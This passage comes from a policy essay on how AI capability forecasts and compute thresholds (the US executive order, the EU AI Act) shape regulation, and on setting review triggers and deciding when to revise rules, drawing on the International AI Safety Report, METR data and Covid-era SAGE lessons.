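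The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reached more governments, since over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. It used scenarios and forecasts from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and from the Forecasting Research Institute. But Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, so including a forecast in their report doesn't show that any government used that forecast.

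Neither document shows that an early AI survey caused a later policy to lag. Proving that would take records like the Inquiry's, such as minutes or emails showing that officials cited a survey's forecast date as a reason to wait and kept waiting after the date had changed.

Officials may ignore forecasts. Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers have historically underused them, partly because they can't tell from a probability alone what difference a policy would make. They also point out that AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, but policy did not change dramatically after any one of these events. If officials took little notice of the forecasts, a slow response to a capability jump isn't evidence that the forecasts anchored policy.

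### Compute thresholds

Numbers written into law can persist even without a psychological effect. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report to the government on AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Neither text derives its number from an expert survey, and neither number is a forecast of when an ability will arrive. Both rules rest on the assumption that the amount of computation is a good enough sign of which models need attention.

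That assumption can become outdated quickly. Sarma and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the computation used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold a year, it takes about 18 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the American and European thresholds. A fixed threshold will cover more models each year, including many that are no longer among the most capable.

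A threshold for training computation can also miss capable models. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. An ability that required 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 could then be reached with about 2 × 10²⁴ in 2026, well below the European threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computation while it answers. The threshold doesn't count that computation.

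Both laws allowed for revision. The American order required the commerce secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. A default threshold of 10²⁶ operations applied until the secretary defined those conditions. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The threshold ended because the presidency changed hands, so its history is weak evidence of whether officials would have kept an outdated number.

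The European law lets the Commission, the EU's executive, change the threshold as technology develops and designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A company can also argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk despite exceeding the threshold. The 10²⁵ threshold is therefore a presumption that officials can overrule case by case.

But revision takes time, because under the Act as adopted, the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object to a new threshold, and either can extend this to six. At 4.5-fold growth a year, training computation doubles in about six months. The Act also requires a general review every four years, and over four years training computation would grow about 400-fold if the trend continued. If a threshold stays in force after it has stopped identifying the right models, legal procedure is enough to explain why, so the fourth condition fails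 even though the effect on policy may be the same.

### Review dates and triggers

In March 2020, at its *Thirteenth meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus Covid 19*, SAGE agreed on worst-case assumptions for government planning and said it would review them once it had more data on cases and antibodies. This was the right evidence to use, but SAGE set no date for reviewing the assumptions and did not say what results would require changing them.

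For AI, more frequent reports are one remedy. The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, two shorter updates followed in October and November, and the second report appeared in February 2026. In the second report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. If that refers to an 80% time horizon, METR's result of 3 hours 6 minutes, published only three months later, was about six times as long. An interim update could correct such a figure, but a policy document that included it in February would still need a separate correction.

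Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose in advance which events would prompt officials to reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress. Their examples include AI completing software projects of several weeks without help and AI automating more than half of AI research.

The first trigger needs a more exact definition. If recent models complete one-week tasks half the time, and their time horizon doubles every 131 days, they would reach two-week tasks (80 working hours) in a little over four months. If the trigger requires 80% success, recent models can handle only tasks of about 4 to 10 hours, and they would take roughly 13 to 19 months to reach 80 hours. Officials who had agreed on the trigger could still disagree for a year about whether AI had met it. Resolution rules like those forecasters write for their questions would prevent this.

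Triggers also fire late if the data arrive late. Report 9 considered starting restrictions when weekly intensive care admissions reached a set number. The highest number it tested was 400, which the UK had already passed by 22 March, before the lockdown. At a doubling time of 131 days, METR's 47-day delay in publishing on Claude Mythos 5.2 hides growth of only about 28%, far less than SAGE's six-day delay hid. But outsiders may wait much longer than 47 days to learn about an unreleased model.

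Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that would change policy automatically. They argue that officials can't specify the right threshold in advance, that people will dispute its meaning when AI crosses it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. This is a good argument against automatically imposing a ban or lifting restrictions. It is less convincing against a trigger that only requires officials to meet and publish a decision, for example within 30 days, since they could decide to change nothing.

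The appropriate evidence also depends on the policy. In their scheme, security rules depend on what a model can do, even before its release, because waiting for widespread use could be too late. Governments can base support for workers on measured job losses, provided they have already built the benefit and retraining systems. Funding for research and technical expertise should continue regardless of the latest forecast.

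Their own report also shows how hard it is to keep such evidence current. In one chapter, they give scores of about 85% and 70% for two models on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, as of 20 February 2026. In the next chapter, they describe leading models as "well below expert level" on the same test. The second description may be left over from an earlier draft. An official who read only the table of indicators would have underestimated AI on one of the measures it lists as worth watching.

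### When a rule should stay as it is

Governments also have good reasons not to follow every new forecast. Companies need time to comply with a rule, and courts and regulators need time to learn how to apply it. Sarma and colleagues warn that stopping and restarting research and infrastructure programmes is costly, and that compliance costs can favour large companies over small ones. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious harm.

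Forecasts also reverse direction, as when Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for advanced coding AI moved later during 2025 and then earlier in April 2026. A government that had tied its safety rules to that date would have relaxed them in the winter and tightened them in the spring, probably before most companies had adapted to the first change.

An invented example shows when waiting makes sense. Changing a rule costs 10 units, and an outdated rule costs 2 units a month. A new forecast will either hold for a year or reverse after three months, and if it reverses, the government has to change the rule back. If the government acts at once and the forecast holds, it saves 24 units and spends 10, a gain of 14. If the forecast reverses, it saves 6 and spends 20, a loss of 14. If the government instead waits three months before deciding, it gains 8 if the forecast holds and loses nothing if it reverses.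 Acting at once is better only if the forecast has more than a 70% chance of holding.

If the outdated rule does 10 units of harm a month instead of 2, the government should act immediately, however likely the forecast is to reverse. Acting immediately gains 110 units if the forecast holds and 10 if it reverses, while waiting gains 80 and 0. In March 2020, the harm from waiting doubled every few days. Delay probably does less harm for most AI rules, but that may not be true of a rule about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

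Legislators can avoid some of this trade-off by separating the duties in a law from the numbers that determine when they apply. Companies can then prepare for a stable duty, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, while a regulator updates the threshold. The EU's law already has this structure. The regulator could publish the evidence for the threshold beside it, with the date and the result that would prompt a review, to make an outdated number easier to notice.
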